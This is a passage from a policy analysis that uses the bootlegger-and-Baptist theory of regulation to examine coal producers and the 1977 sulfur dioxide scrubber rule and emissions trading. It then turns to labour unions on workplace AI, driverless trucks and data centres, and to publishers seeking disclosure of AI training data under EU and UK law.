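Coal producers in the eastern United States supported a costly standard for new power plants in the Clean Air Act amendments of 1977 because of the equipment the plants would have to install. They stood to gain whether or not the air became much cleaner, whereas State Farm could profit from the airbag rule only if airbags prevented injuries. Yandle gave the 1977 rule his bootlegger-Baptist award for the 1970s.

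### Two ways to cut sulfur dioxide

Burning coal releases sulfur dioxide, which contributes to respiratory illness. Some of the gas turns into sulfates in the air, which can travel long distances as fine particles or fall as acid rain. American power plants emitted 18.6 million tons of sulfur dioxide in 1975, and in 1976 they produced 64% of the country's sulfur dioxide emissions.

A plant can reduce these emissions by burning low-sulfur coal. Most of this coal in the United States lies west of the Mississippi, while coal in the Midwest and parts of Appalachia contains much more sulfur. A plant can instead burn high-sulfur coal and fit a scrubber, which typically sprays a mixture of water and limestone into the exhaust. The limestone reacts with the sulfur dioxide and leaves a sludge that the plant must dispose of.

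The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at first let power plants choose how to limit their sulfur dioxide emissions. Its 1971 standard allowed a new plant to emit up to 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units (BTU) of heat in its fuel, or about 30 pounds for a typical ton of coal. A plant that bought coal with little enough sulfur did not need a scrubber. The 1977 amendments moved towards prescribing a method by requiring new plants to remove a percentage of the sulfur in whatever coal they burned.

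Suppose a utility in Illinois is planning a new plant. Local coal costs $1.00 per million BTU and would release 6 pounds of sulfur dioxide. Western coal costs $1.30 with rail freight and would release 1 pound. A scrubber that removes 90% of the sulfur dioxide adds 50 cents, whichever coal the plant burns. Under the 1971 standard, the utility could burn western coal without a scrubber for $1.30 or local coal with one for $1.50, so it would choose western coal. If every new plant must remove 90%, western coal needs the scrubber too and costs $1.80, so the utility would choose local coal at $1.50.

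The percentage rule still reduces pollution in this example, from 1 pound to 0.6. But the utility spends an extra 20 cents to avoid 0.4 pounds, or $1,000 a ton, and another plant might be able to avoid a ton for much less. If the local coal released 10 pounds instead of 6, the scrubbed plant would emit 1 pound, and the extra 20 cents would not reduce pollution at all.

### How the requirement became law

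Environmentalists wanted scrubbers before the coal producers did. In the early 1970s many utilities planned to comply with local air-quality limits by building smokestacks up to 1,000 feet high, which spread the pollution over a wider area. Environmental groups fought this in court and came to see mandatory scrubbers as the solution. Navajo communities had a more direct grievance, because large power plants near their homes in the Southwest could meet the 1971 standard by burning local low-sulfur coal without a scrubber. In 1976 the Sierra Club and two Navajo chapters petitioned EPA to require a 90% cut.

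The best-known account of what followed is *Clean coal/dirty air* (1981), by Ackerman and Hassler of Yale Law School. In the subtitle, they called the outcome a "multibillion-dollar bail-out" for high-sulfur coal producers. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Clean Coal/ Dirty Air/ Trading Filth (A)* (2011), a teaching case drawn largely from their work, follows the negotiations year by year.

In 1976, House committee staff were looking for a way to protect regions whose air was still cleaner than the law required. They adopted the Navajos' idea of requiring scrubbers on all new plants, but stated it explicitly only in the report that accompanied the bill. Eastern coal producers, who had been working with the utilities to weaken pollution standards, changed sides because universal scrubbing would remove their customers' reason to buy western coal. Surprisingly, a Sierra Club lawyer also complained that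 high-sulfur coal was having trouble finding buyers. The utilities focused on the rules for clean-air regions, so no major lobby argued against compulsory scrubbing.

The United Mine Workers, whose members worked mostly in eastern mines, had the same stake as the producers. Accounts of the coalition usually include the union, although the producers' lobbying is better documented.

The 1976 bill failed after opponents threatened a filibuster. The next year President Jimmy Carter wanted power plants to burn more coal and less imported oil, and his energy plan included scrubbers as an environmental safeguard. The law that Congress passed in August 1977 required a percentage reduction in emissions but let EPA choose the percentage, and it generally barred EPA from prescribing particular equipment. The two provisions were hard to reconcile, because only a scrubber could achieve a high enough percentage.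 The law in effect required scrubbers without naming them.

### The dispute over the emissions ceiling

In September 1978 EPA proposed requiring every new plant to remove 85% of its sulfur dioxide, while keeping the 1.2-pound ceiling. Its planning staff came to prefer a much lower ceiling of 0.55 pounds, which plants could meet with any mixture of cleaner coal and scrubbing. No untreated coal could meet this limit, so every plant would need some scrubbing, but those with cleaner coal would need less. EPA's computer model predicted that this ceiling would lead to lower national emissions than universal 90% scrubbing and save hundreds of millions of dollars.

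The coalition of environmentalists and coal producers split over this proposal. Environmental groups also wanted full scrubbing in the West, but they considered the lower ceiling a victory. Coal producers opposed the ceiling because some of their coal would exceed it even after 90% scrubbing. The local coal in the Illinois example would still emit 0.6 pounds. The utilities also disliked the expense of a lower ceiling and rejoined their former allies.

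*Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), the D.C. Circuit appeals court decision on the final standard, describes the lobbying in detail. At a meeting in April 1979, EPA estimated that with a 0.55-pound ceiling, 12 to 25% of coal reserves in the eastern Midwest would need more than 90% scrubbing. The National Coal Association, the producers' trade group, presented similar figures. Later that month the Senate majority leader, Robert Byrd of West Virginia, called EPA's administrator to his office to meet with the association's officials. EPA kept the ceiling at 1.2 pounds.

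The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, argued in court that an "ex parte blitz", meaning private lobbying after the public comment period had closed, had changed EPA's position. The judges found nothing unlawful. Byrd had talked about the standard's effect on coal, which Congress had made a legitimate concern. One aim of the 1977 law was to have new plants burn high-sulfur coal, leaving the cleaner coal for older plants where controls were harder to fit. Because of that aim, the court could not treat protecting the producers' market as an improper reason for EPA's decision. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Upholds NSPS for Coal-Fired Plants* (1981), people closely involved in the case said that EPA's published reasons were its real ones.

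The producers had supported the more expensive approach in 1977, then opposed a stricter ceiling that promised cleaner air for less money. Both positions served their interest in selling high-sulfur coal. Their profits depended on how power plants cut pollution, and they cared how much was cut only when a limit threatened to exclude their coal. The bootleggers-and-Baptists theory explains this case much better than it explains OpenAI's lobbying, because anyone who knew the sulfur content of the producers' coal could have predicted which clauses they would support.

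### What the rule cost and what it achieved

The final standard, issued in June 1979, required most plants to cut sulfur dioxide emissions by 90%, but only by 70% if they emitted less than 0.6 pounds per million Btu of fuel burned. The lower requirement allowed plants to use dry scrubbers, a newer design that used less water and was expected to cost less.

Ackerman and Hassler argued that the new policy would cost the public tens of billions of dollars and leave some populous areas with dirtier air than if EPA had done nothing. The second claim depends on how utilities use old plants, which the standard did not cover. When a rule makes new plants more expensive, utilities build fewer of them and run the old ones longer and harder.

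The court reproduced EPA's forecasts for 1995. If utilities used ordinary wet scrubbers, new plants would emit 3.8 million tons less than under the 1971 standard, but older coal plants and oil-fired plants would emit about 0.8 million tons more, cancelling roughly a fifth of the gain. With dry scrubbers, the increase would cancel closer to an eighth. The rule would cost $3.3 billion to $3.6 billion a year, or more than $1,000 for each ton of pollution avoided. EPA defended its 70% option with the same reasoning about old plants, saying that a stricter rule might delay their retirement.

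The forecasts also show that the eastern coal industry as a whole had less to gain than its high-sulfur producers did. With wet scrubbers, the East would receive 71 million tons of western coal in 1995 instead of 122 million, and Midwestern mines would produce 15% more than under the old standard. Appalachian mines, some of which sold low-sulfur coal, would produce 4% less.

Smith and Randle, in *Comment on Beyond the New Deal*, replied that Ackerman and Hassler had mostly attacked the 1978 proposal, which EPA never adopted. Smith, an EPA official, had managed one of the agency's studies of the standard, and Randle was a former colleague. They calculated that the proposal would have raised emissions in the industrial Midwest by 171,000 tons in 1995, while the final rule would reduce them there by 186,000 tons and nationally by 14%. Their estimates depended on dry scrubbers being as cheap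 as EPA hoped, and no American power plant was yet operating one.

They also pointed out that the final rule and the low ceiling had almost the same predicted cost, and that the difference in emissions was within the model's margin of error. If that was right, the coal producers' victory over the ceiling did little damage, because officials had softened the percentage requirement that went with it.

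Smith and Randle also made a practical case for requiring scrubbers. Low-sulfur coal typically cost 20% more than high-sulfur coal, so a plant that relied on it could save money by secretly buying the dirtier kind. A utility with a scrubber had already committed to most of the expense and had less reason to cheat. This argument is good when inspectors have to rely on coal samples, but weaker when a monitor continuously measures smokestack emissions, as the 1979 standard required.

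### Whether the rule needed its coal allies

Congress would probably have amended the law in any case. The Sierra Club had won a court ruling that stopped EPA from approving state plans that let air quality decline in clean regions, and much new industry in the West depended on Congress settling the matter. Scrubbers also had support within the government. In July 1977, EPA recommended them as the best way to protect public health while power plants switched from oil to coal (EPA 1977).

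The producers' support probably had more effect on the form of the rule. If they had stayed with the utilities, Congress might have kept a simple limit on emissions and lowered it, which could have achieved more for the same money. But the bill would have had another powerful opponent, a year after a threatened filibuster had stopped the previous bill. The evidence doesn't show whether the lower limit or the added opposition would have mattered more.

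The coalition was only partly to blame for the old plants. Congress had exempted them from the federal standard for new plants in 1970, years before the coal producers changed sides, so the scrubber rule added to an existing incentive to keep them running. NYU Law's *A Law's Tragic Flaw* describes research by Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke, who found that utilities ran such plants for decades longer than legislators had expected and that the resulting pollution killed hundreds of thousands of people.

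National emissions did fall, by about 25% from their 1972 peak according to the Cato Institute's *Acid Rain*, while coal use grew by about 40%. *Acid Rain* credits the Clean Air Act's controls in general. Scrubbers were only one of these. Many utilities later fitted them to existing plants, which the 1977 rule had not covered, especially after EPA ordered further cuts in 2005.

### Trading in sulfur dioxide

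In 1990 Congress tried another approach, putting old and new plants under a single national limit on sulfur dioxide. The government gave each plant allowances, each a permit to emit one ton. A plant that emitted less than its allowances covered could sell or save the rest, and one that emitted more had to buy extra allowances or pay a fine of $2,000 a ton. The program began in 1995 with 263 of the dirtiest generating units. From 2000 it covered about 3,200, with a cap of 8.95 million tons a year, roughly half of what power plants had emitted in 1980.

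Suppose an allowance costs $300 a ton, or 15 cents a pound, and the Illinois utility is free to choose its method. Western coal without a scrubber now costs $1.45 per million BTU, including allowances for the 1 pound of sulfur dioxide it emits. Local coal with a scrubber costs $1.59, including allowances for 0.6 pounds. The utility would choose western coal unless allowances cost more than $1,000 a ton. The owner of an old plant pays the same price for allowances, so keeping the plant open no longer avoids the cost of controlling its sulfur dioxide.

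*The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) reports that power plants' sulfur dioxide emissions fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004, from 15.9 million to 10.2 million tons, even though the plants generated 25% more electricity from coal. Emissions reached the cap in 2007 and fell to 5.1 million tons by 2010, though EPA's 2005 rule probably accounts for some of the later decline. Estimates of how much money the trading program saved, compared with rules prescribing how plants must cut emissions, range from 15% to 90%, depending on the rule used for comparison. The health benefits were far larger than predicted. Recent estimates put the program's total benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year and its costs at no more than $2 billion.

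Trading was only one reason for the low cost. Congress had deregulated the railways between 1976 and 1980, and cheaper freight made western coal attractive to many more plants. But utilities could take full advantage of this only because the program let them switch to that coal instead of building scrubbers.

High-sulfur coal producers won incentives for early use of scrubbers in the 1990 law. These may have made the program more expensive than necessary, but they could not increase total pollution in the long run, because the cap limited the number of allowances however each plant chose to comply. The percentage requirement for new plants remained alongside the trading program, and in the mid-2000s EPA proposed replacing it with a limit on sulfur dioxide based on the amount of energy a plant produced.

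## Labour unions, workplace AI and data centres

Labour unions have jobs at stake in AI rules, as the miners' union did in the scrubber rule, but their interests conflict and they disagree with one another. AI could replace office workers, performers and truck drivers, while electricians, plumbers and carpenters gain work as the industry grows because they build the data centres where AI models run.

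Teachers' unions are harder to classify. *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) has joined Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic in a programme that trains schoolteachers to use AI. The AFT's California affiliate also sponsored AB 2148, a 2026 law that requires employees and contractors in public schools to be people. These positions are compatible because a teacher whose job can't legally be given to a chatbot has less to fear from learning to use one, although a school might still use AI to manage with fewer teachers.

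### California's workplace laws

Employers use software to rank workers, assign tasks and flag people for discipline. One company put AI cameras in its delivery vans to score its drivers' safety, but the system marked drivers down when other cars cut them off, and some missed a bonus as a result. The example comes from a legislative analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), which also cites a survey that the unions relied on. In that survey, 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers, and a fifth of those managers sometimes let it decide alone. ResumeBuilder, a company that sells help with job applications, ran the survey, so the figures are only a rough guide.

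In 2025 California's legislature passed SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, written by Jerry McNerney, the senator behind SB 813. The bill would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire anyone, and from using it to punish union organisers or infer a worker's religion, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. He thought its notice requirements would burden businesses using harmless tools, and he objected to a clause restricting the use of customer ratings.

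The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) sponsored a narrower version, SB 947, the next year. The new bill dropped the clause on customer ratings and no longer required employers to notify workers before using the software. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026.

Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), from July 2027 an employer that relies mainly on software to discipline or fire someone must have a person corroborate the decision. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it used the software and, on request, describe the employee's own data. If the reviewer finds the software's output inaccurate or can't corroborate it, the employer can't use that output. The text also puts the burden of proof on the employer in most disputes and sets a $500 penalty for each violation.

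Lawmakers weakened the bill before passing it. An early version let workers sue under it, but lawmakers later removed that right, according to successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). In June the bill still covered independent contractors and "deactivation", the term ride-hailing companies use for cutting a driver off from the app. The final law covers only employees, so it probably misses many of the people whom software manages most closely. Uber and Lyft had opposed the bill and would have wanted contractors excluded.

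The June version also required the human reviewer to investigate independently, but the final law allows the reviewer to use the same data as the software. A manager who looked only at the record of sudden braking, and not at the delivery van's video of the other car cutting in, might repeat the software's mistake. The employer could then treat the decision as corroborated.

One clause benefits unions in particular. It allows a union contract to waive the whole law if the contract does so explicitly, sets out pay and conditions, and protects workers from "algorithmic management". Employers without a union contract cannot waive the law. If a warehouse company disciplined 2,000 people a year based on software recommendations, and complying with the law cost $150 a case, a waiver would save the company up to $300,000 a year. The union could ask for something in return, such as its own appeals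 process or higher pay.

This looks like a bootlegger's clause by Yandle's test, since it gives unions something to trade and employers a small reason to accept a union. But it distorts the law only slightly, because the contract must replace the protection it waives and workers in other companies lose nothing. California has long allowed similar exceptions to its overtime and sick leave rules.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, supported the bill alongside the unions. The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition and warned that small employers would face costly litigation over any mistake. Its allies included the state's apartment owners, two insurance trade groups, hospitals, school administrators and many local governments. Landlords and insurers have very different interests in AI liability or rent-setting software, but they shared an interest in this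 bill because they all employ people.

Newsom signed three other workplace AI laws that day. AB 1883 restricts surveillance that infers workers' emotions or collects data from their nervous systems, and AB 1331 generally bans surveillance technology in workplace bathrooms. According to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), SB 951 adds information about AI to the notices that employers must already give before mass layoffs. This requirement applies only if AI "wholly or substantially" caused the job losses. Few layoffs have a single cause, so an employer that doesn't want to mention AI can often cite another cause.

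Several union-backed laws from the same month reserve work for people. SB 928 prevents California State University from replacing its teaching staff with AI. AB 1609, sponsored by a communications workers' union, requires businesses to connect customers to a person within 15 minutes of a request. Many customers will welcome this, but a long wait is not much of a safety risk. AB 1979, sponsored by the nurses' union, keeps licensed professionals in charge of clinical decisions. It is harder to classify because a nurse who catches an AI's dangerous error is also keeping a job that AI might have taken.

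### Human drivers in autonomous trucks

The Teamsters co-sponsored SB 947, which allows employers to use AI but regulates how. For trucks, however, they have wanted a person in every cab. In 2023 they sponsored AB 316, which would have required human safety drivers in heavy autonomous trucks for at least five years. Highway safety advocates backed it, while driverless-technology companies and business groups opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023). Newsom vetoed the bill, and a year later he vetoed AB 2286, which was nearly identical. In his *AB 2286 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) noted that 35 jurisdictions had authorised tests of such vehicles and that only California actively prohibited them. He added that his office had offered several rounds of amendments, but the bill's backers had accepted none.

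In 2025 the Teamsters supported AB 33, which would have required a human operator in any autonomous vehicle that delivered goods to a home or business. The Assembly passed it 57 to 7, but it stalled in the Senate that September.

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then settled the question without the legislature. Under rules it adopted in April 2026, companies must test heavy driverless trucks for 500,000 miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one before deploying them. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that companies must submit a "safety case", a structured argument that their hardware, software and operations are safe.

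The Teamsters argue that driverless trucks are dangerous partly because of their weight. A loaded truck can weigh 80,000 pounds, up to 16 times as much as the robotaxis whose malfunctions have made news in California. In a statement on the new rules, Teamsters California (2026) also complained that companies would not fully disclose their safety data. The industry replies that driverless trucks will save lives and relieve a shortage of drivers.

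Neither side has good evidence about the safety of driverless heavy trucks. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 33* (2025) counted 824 collision reports involving autonomous vehicles by early June 2025, none of them linked to a death. But the state does not sort the reports by severity, and the count means little without the number of miles driven. The count also can't have included driverless heavy trucks, because California still banned them.

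The required test miles won't settle the matter either, because fatal crashes are too rare. American trucks have roughly 1.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which works out to 0.015 in a million miles of testing. A truck ten times as dangerous would still have an 86% chance of completing both phases without one. Officials will learn more from minor collisions, hard braking and system failures, which happen far more often and must be reported by companies.

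The evidence about jobs is also poor. The DMV estimated that its rules would eliminate no jobs, an estimate that Teamsters California (2026) called outrageous when it sued the department in August. The union claims in its lawsuit that driverless trucks could eventually eliminate the jobs of more than 200,000 employed drivers and affect a similar number of self-employed ones, according to Engadget's *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*. In 2023 Lorena Gonzalez, the head of the state's union federation, put the loss at a quarter of a million jobs, according to Fortune (2023). The legislator who introduced AB 33 said up to three million transport-related jobs were at risk.

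These estimates differ partly because they cover different periods and groups of workers. The DMV used a shortened procedure for rules with an economic effect of less than $50 million in the first year. Few drivers would lose their jobs that soon, since a company with no test miles needs a million before it can carry freight commercially. The union counts nearly everyone who might eventually be replaced, which is the more useful number for a driver choosing a career. It argues in its legal complaint that the state should have studied the question openly before changing the rules.

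A human-operator requirement could protect these jobs even if driverless trucks were safer. Suppose a truck costs $2.50 a mile to run, including $1 for the driver. The main saving from automation is that dollar. If a qualified operator must ride along, the company still pays it and has little reason to buy the technology. Like the scrubber rule, the requirement prescribes a method instead of a result. A rule setting a maximum crash rate would let a company remove the driver once it proved its trucks met the standard.

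AB 33's details also suggest that jobs mattered at least as much as safety. Its requirement covered driverless vehicles carrying parcels but not those carrying passengers, even on the same residential street. The state would have had to review the requirement by 2031 or after five years of testing, and to consider employment as well as public safety in deciding whether to keep it. The bill's author said it would protect "public safety and workers' livelihoods" (Office of Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, 2025).

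The focus on deliveries had some basis in safety. Local streets are less predictable than motorways, and the DMV was proposing to keep heavy autonomous vehicles off most streets with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less. Groups with no driving jobs to protect took both sides on AB 33. A consumer federation and a motorcyclists' group supported it, while organisations of blind people, who could gain a great deal from driverless cars, opposed it.

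In September 2026 Newsom signed another law on autonomous vehicles, SB 1246, which requires remote drivers to hold a licence valid in California and to work in the United States. According to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), the legislature justified the location rule by the delay in communicating with a distant vehicle. Delay matters, since a truck at 65 miles an hour travels about 19 feet in a fifth of a second. But the rule would let someone in Maine drive a vehicle in San Diego remotely while barring someone in Tijuana, who is much closer. It would make more sense as a way to keep remote drivers within reach of American courts or to protect American jobs. The law's findings also mention displaced transport workers.

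The federation accepted a much weaker bill on workplace software and got a law within a year of the veto, while the truck bills' backers turned down Newsom's amendments and, two years later, had neither a law nor the old ban. They may have had no acceptable compromise, because a driver who is only sometimes required can't count on a job. Holding out could still work, since the Teamsters want a court to cancel the DMV's rules and Xavier Becerra, the Democratic candidate for governor in 2026, promised to reverse them if elected.

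### Union support for frontier AI laws

Workplace bills have obvious benefits for unions, but frontier AI laws offer them very little. Illinois's SB 315, which Dougherty (2026) describes in *Illinois Governor Signs AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*, is typical and closely follows California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. It requires the largest developers to explain how they assess the risk of catastrophes, such as a model helping someone to build a biological weapon, and to report dangerous incidents within 72 hours. This approach would not stop a company from replacing its staff with a model that had passed every safety check.

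The most prominent union endorsement of a frontier AI bill came from SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, which urged Newsom to sign SB 1047 in 2024. The bill, a stricter forerunner of SB 53, would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm. More than a hundred actors, directors and other entertainment figures signed a separate letter in support. Their support brought the bill publicity, but Newsom vetoed it.

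SAG-AFTRA had no clear financial stake in SB 1047, which did not cover imitations of actors' voices or faces. The union may have hoped that any burden on AI developers would slow the technology, or its leaders may have believed the warnings about AI's dangers. On this bill it fits the role of the "Baptist", who supports regulation on principle, better than that of the "bootlegger", who profits from it, though it clearly has money at stake in laws on digital replicas.

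Advocacy groups, including Encode, sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. Unions have instead sponsored bills that regulate employers. Olson's theory would predict this, since union members gain more from those bills than from laws on frontier AI.

SB 53's whistleblower protection is the clause most likely to reflect a labour interest. It bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report catastrophic risks. Unions generally favour such protections, and SB 947 contains a similar ban on retaliation. But few employees of frontier developers belong to unions, so the clause brings unions hardly any members or bargaining power. Campaigners for safer models would have wanted it even if there were no unions, because a developer's own staff will often be the first to know about a danger.

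### The split over data centres

Unions disagree most openly about data centres. Private spending on nonresidential construction, excluding data centres, was nearly 8% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier. Spending on data centres reached a record $6.5 billion in July and accounted for all of that month's growth in nonresidential construction. Mills Rodrigo puts data centre spending over two years at more than $133 billion, an average of about $5.5 billion a month. The boom has allowed one Northern Virginia branch of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) to take on hundreds of new apprentices.

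AI companies have made agreements with building unions. In March 2026 North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 unions, announced a partnership with OpenAI to train construction workers. In April it announced a labour agreement for a data-centre campus that OpenAI and the software company Oracle are building in Michigan. Building unions have also been among the most active opponents of moratoria on data-centre construction, both in state legislatures and in Washington.

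The alliance helps both sides. A technology company that asks a Democratic legislator to reject a moratorium is defending its profits, but an electricians' union can make the same request on behalf of a few thousand local families. The union therefore supplies the sympathetic public argument that Yandle assigned to the Baptists, although its financial interest is as direct as the company's.

Construction workers also depend on growth more than the AI companies do. If a campus employs 1,000 electricians for two years, they need another campus of the same size afterwards to stay employed. Under a moratorium, the companies would keep their existing data centres, but the electricians would be looking for work as soon as current projects ended.

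Union officials disagree about whether to support data centres. In August 2026 Don Slaiman, political coordinator of the Northern Virginia branch of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, argued in the New York Times that people who want to keep streaming films, banking online and using chatbots should support them. Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, replied in the Guardian that unions should unite against building data centres because of the technology they make possible.

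Turner's members would gain less from winning any particular fight than Slaiman's would lose from a defeat. An electrician knows which project will pay next year's wages. A clerk's job is no safer if the town rejects a data centre, because the employer can use a model that runs in another state. This may explain why the building unions have campaigned harder, even though far more workers could eventually lose jobs to AI than gain construction work.

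The AFL-CIO, the federation to which most large American unions belong, has avoided taking sides on data centres. Seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data centre in their area, but the federation has not joined them. Its president, Liz Shuler, celebrated California's workplace laws, which don't threaten construction jobs. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), appeared at the event where Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill for a national moratorium, but said her union did not support one. Critics could doubt the AFT's independence on this issue because of its partnership with AI companies, but loyalty to fellow unions would explain its position equally well.

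In October 2026, a group of building unions and businesses began campaigning for what it called "common-sense" regulation of data centres, according to Law360's *Coalition Shows Tension In Union Response To Data Centers*. Supporting mild rules may be the group's best way to avoid a moratorium, particularly after opponents of data centres won local ballot measures in the midterm elections.

Most limits on data centres are not AI safety rules. In 2026 the House passed a bill by a large majority that would make state regulators consider charging data centres for the full cost of their electricity, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). That could protect households from higher bills, but it wouldn't make any model less dangerous. If a county rejects a data centre and the developer builds it elsewhere, residents avoid the noise and water use,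 but the developer can still train the same model.

A national moratorium might reduce the hazard, since training the most capable models takes enormous computing power. If it slowed their development, researchers and lawmakers would have more time to prepare. But it would also restrict data centres for banks and streaming services, place no limits on training in existing ones, and encourage companies to build abroad. A safety campaigner could reasonably support it as a crude way to gain time, especially if nothing better seemed likely to pass. Doing so would antagonise the building unions, which have no comparable reason to fight a law like SB 53.

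### The 2026 declaration

In March 2026 a wider alliance published a declaration of 34 principles on AI. The signatories included the AFT, SAG-AFTRA, Public Citizen and several religious organisations, as well as Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. They agreed on broad aims, such as keeping humans in charge and preventing concentrations of power. The newspaper Dawn reported that they also backed a few specific measures: labels on AI-generated content, no legal personhood for AI systems, and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm.

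The Future of Life Institute, which wrote the strict model bill on developer liability, helped coordinate the declaration. Its chair, Max Tegmark, called the competition between AI companies a "race to replace" and warned that superintelligence could by definition take over every human job. In 2023 the institute had asked laboratories to pause training because of the risks to society. By focusing its appeal on jobs, it gave unions a reason to care about the most capable models even if they doubted those models could cause a catastrophe.

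The institute, which Yandle's theory would cast as the Baptist, supplied the money. That month it began an $8 million advertising campaign called "Protect What's Human" in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The unions contributed their names and access to their members, which may have been more valuable than money to a group that critics in Silicon Valley and the White House dismiss as doomers.

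Little evidence suggests that the declaration itself led its signatories to lobby together. Bannon and SAG-AFTRA both opposed federal preemption in 2025, before the declaration existed. Public Citizen joined the September 2026 letter to the Senate on binding safety standards, but it often signs such letters and might well have signed this one anyway. The AFT kept its partnership with three AI companies and declined to support a moratorium on data centres. Signing a statement of principles did not harm the union's dealings with AI companies, but it could have lost the training programme if it had lobbied for criminal penalties against their executives.

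## Publishers, film and music companies in AI lawmaking

Unions mostly want to limit what employers do with AI, while publishers, film studios and record companies have mixed interests. AI can replace the articles, films and songs they sell, as margarine replaces butter in Stigler's example. But it can also increase demand for those works, as bread does for butter, because developers need them to train their models. A publisher that hopes to sell licences therefore has a reason to want AI development to continue.

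Rights holders want developers to ask permission before copying their works, to pay for the copies, and to disclose which works they used. Disclosure matters most in practice, because a novelist who doesn't know a developer copied her book can't refuse permission or demand payment.

### What a list of works can reveal

Safety campaigners, like publishers, want to know what data a model was trained on, and both face the objection that a company's choice of data is a trade secret. Any disclosure rule would make developers keep records of where their data came from, which would help safety evaluators as well as publishers' lawyers.

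However, the evaluator needs different information from the lawyer, who needs titles. To judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, an evaluator would ask whether the developer trained it on laboratory methods for handling dangerous viruses, how the developer filtered such material out, and how much got past the filter. A list of copyrighted works contains almost none of this information. Many of the relevant documents are government reports or freely licensed papers, and copyright doesn't protect the facts in any of them. Rights holders usually want the list published, but evaluators may prefer confidential access, because a public list of the most dangerous documents might help someone looking for them.

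Evaluators also need to know whether their tests are contaminated, meaning that the questions appeared in the training data. A list of the books in the training data would not show this. Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly, but it had memorised the answers to 100 of the questions from its training data. It got only 60 of the other 100 right, so its real score is 60%, not 80%.

Copyright claims can also make developers more secretive. When Meta described its first Llama model in February 2023, it listed Books3, a collection of pirated books, among its training data. Authors who sued the company that July cited the description. When Meta released Llama 2 the same month, it described the training data only as a new mix of publicly available sources. The lawsuit came too late to fully explain the change, and Meta also had competitors to consider, but a developer that names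 the books it copied exposes itself to lawsuits. Without a legal duty to disclose, copyright disputes unrelated to safety can leave evaluators with less information about training data.

### The EU's training summaries

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no copyright rules for AI models. ChatGPT appeared while the European Parliament was still working on the text, and organisations of authors, musicians and press publishers began to call for disclosure. In June 2023 the Parliament voted to make developers publish a summary of the copyrighted data they had trained on.

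Article 53 of the final law requires "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training", whether or not that content is under copyright. Extending the summary to uncopyrighted material made it more useful to people worried about safety. It may also have suited developers, who would otherwise have had to work out which of billions of pages were under copyright. Developers must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which lets companies copy works for data analysis unless the owner has opted out.

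The law left the form of the summary to the Commission, which received more than 430 responses when it consulted on this and other questions in 2024. The Commission's *General FAQ* names copyright holders as an example of the people the summary should help. In July 2025, the Commission published the template in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. Developers have to describe their main data collections and list the websites that supplied the most data, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explained. Large developers must list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content taken from them.

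If a developer copied text from five million domains, it would list 500,000 of them. A newspaper would probably find its site on the list but could not tell which articles the developer had used, and someone with a small blog would probably not find it listed. That month, about 40 European organisations of authors, performers, publishers and producers complained that the Commission's measures failed to protect them.

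In the template, developers also describe in general terms how they remove illegal content. This is of some interest to safety evaluators, but it doesn't cover legal material that could be dangerous, such as a virology paper. Separate technical documentation is more useful to them because it covers how a developer selected and filtered its data. Developers must give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request, but it is not public. This is a sensible arrangement, since safety officials need different information from rights holders, who get the public summary.

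The copyright duties apply more widely than the documentation duty. A developer that releases a model under an open-source licence must publish the summary and have a copyright policy, but it has to keep the technical file only if the model is powerful enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaching them in August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market in August 2025 into compliance.

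### The House of Lords and the UK data bill

In December 2024 the British government proposed to let AI developers train models on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. The consultation drew 11,520 responses, according to *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament* (Wilkins, 2026), and most of the creative industries rejected the proposal. Elton John and Paul McCartney campaigned against it, and in February 2025 newspapers across the country printed the same protest on their front pages.

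Beeban Kidron, a former film producer and independent member of the House of Lords, tried to add a disclosure duty to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was mostly about other uses of data. On 12 May 2025 the Lords backed amendments that would have required AI companies to disclose the copyrighted material they had trained on and given the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, power to enforce the duty. The Creative Rights in AI Coalition, an alliance of rights holders, supported the amendments, according to BCLP's *AI and copyright*.

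The House of Commons, where the government had a large majority, objected that enforcement could cost public money. Kidron then removed the specific enforcement requirements and changed "must" to "may", as the magazine publishers' association PPA (2025) told its members. The Lords passed the new version on 19 May, but the Commons rejected that too, and the only reason it gave was again "charges on public funds", according to the House of Lords' *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025).

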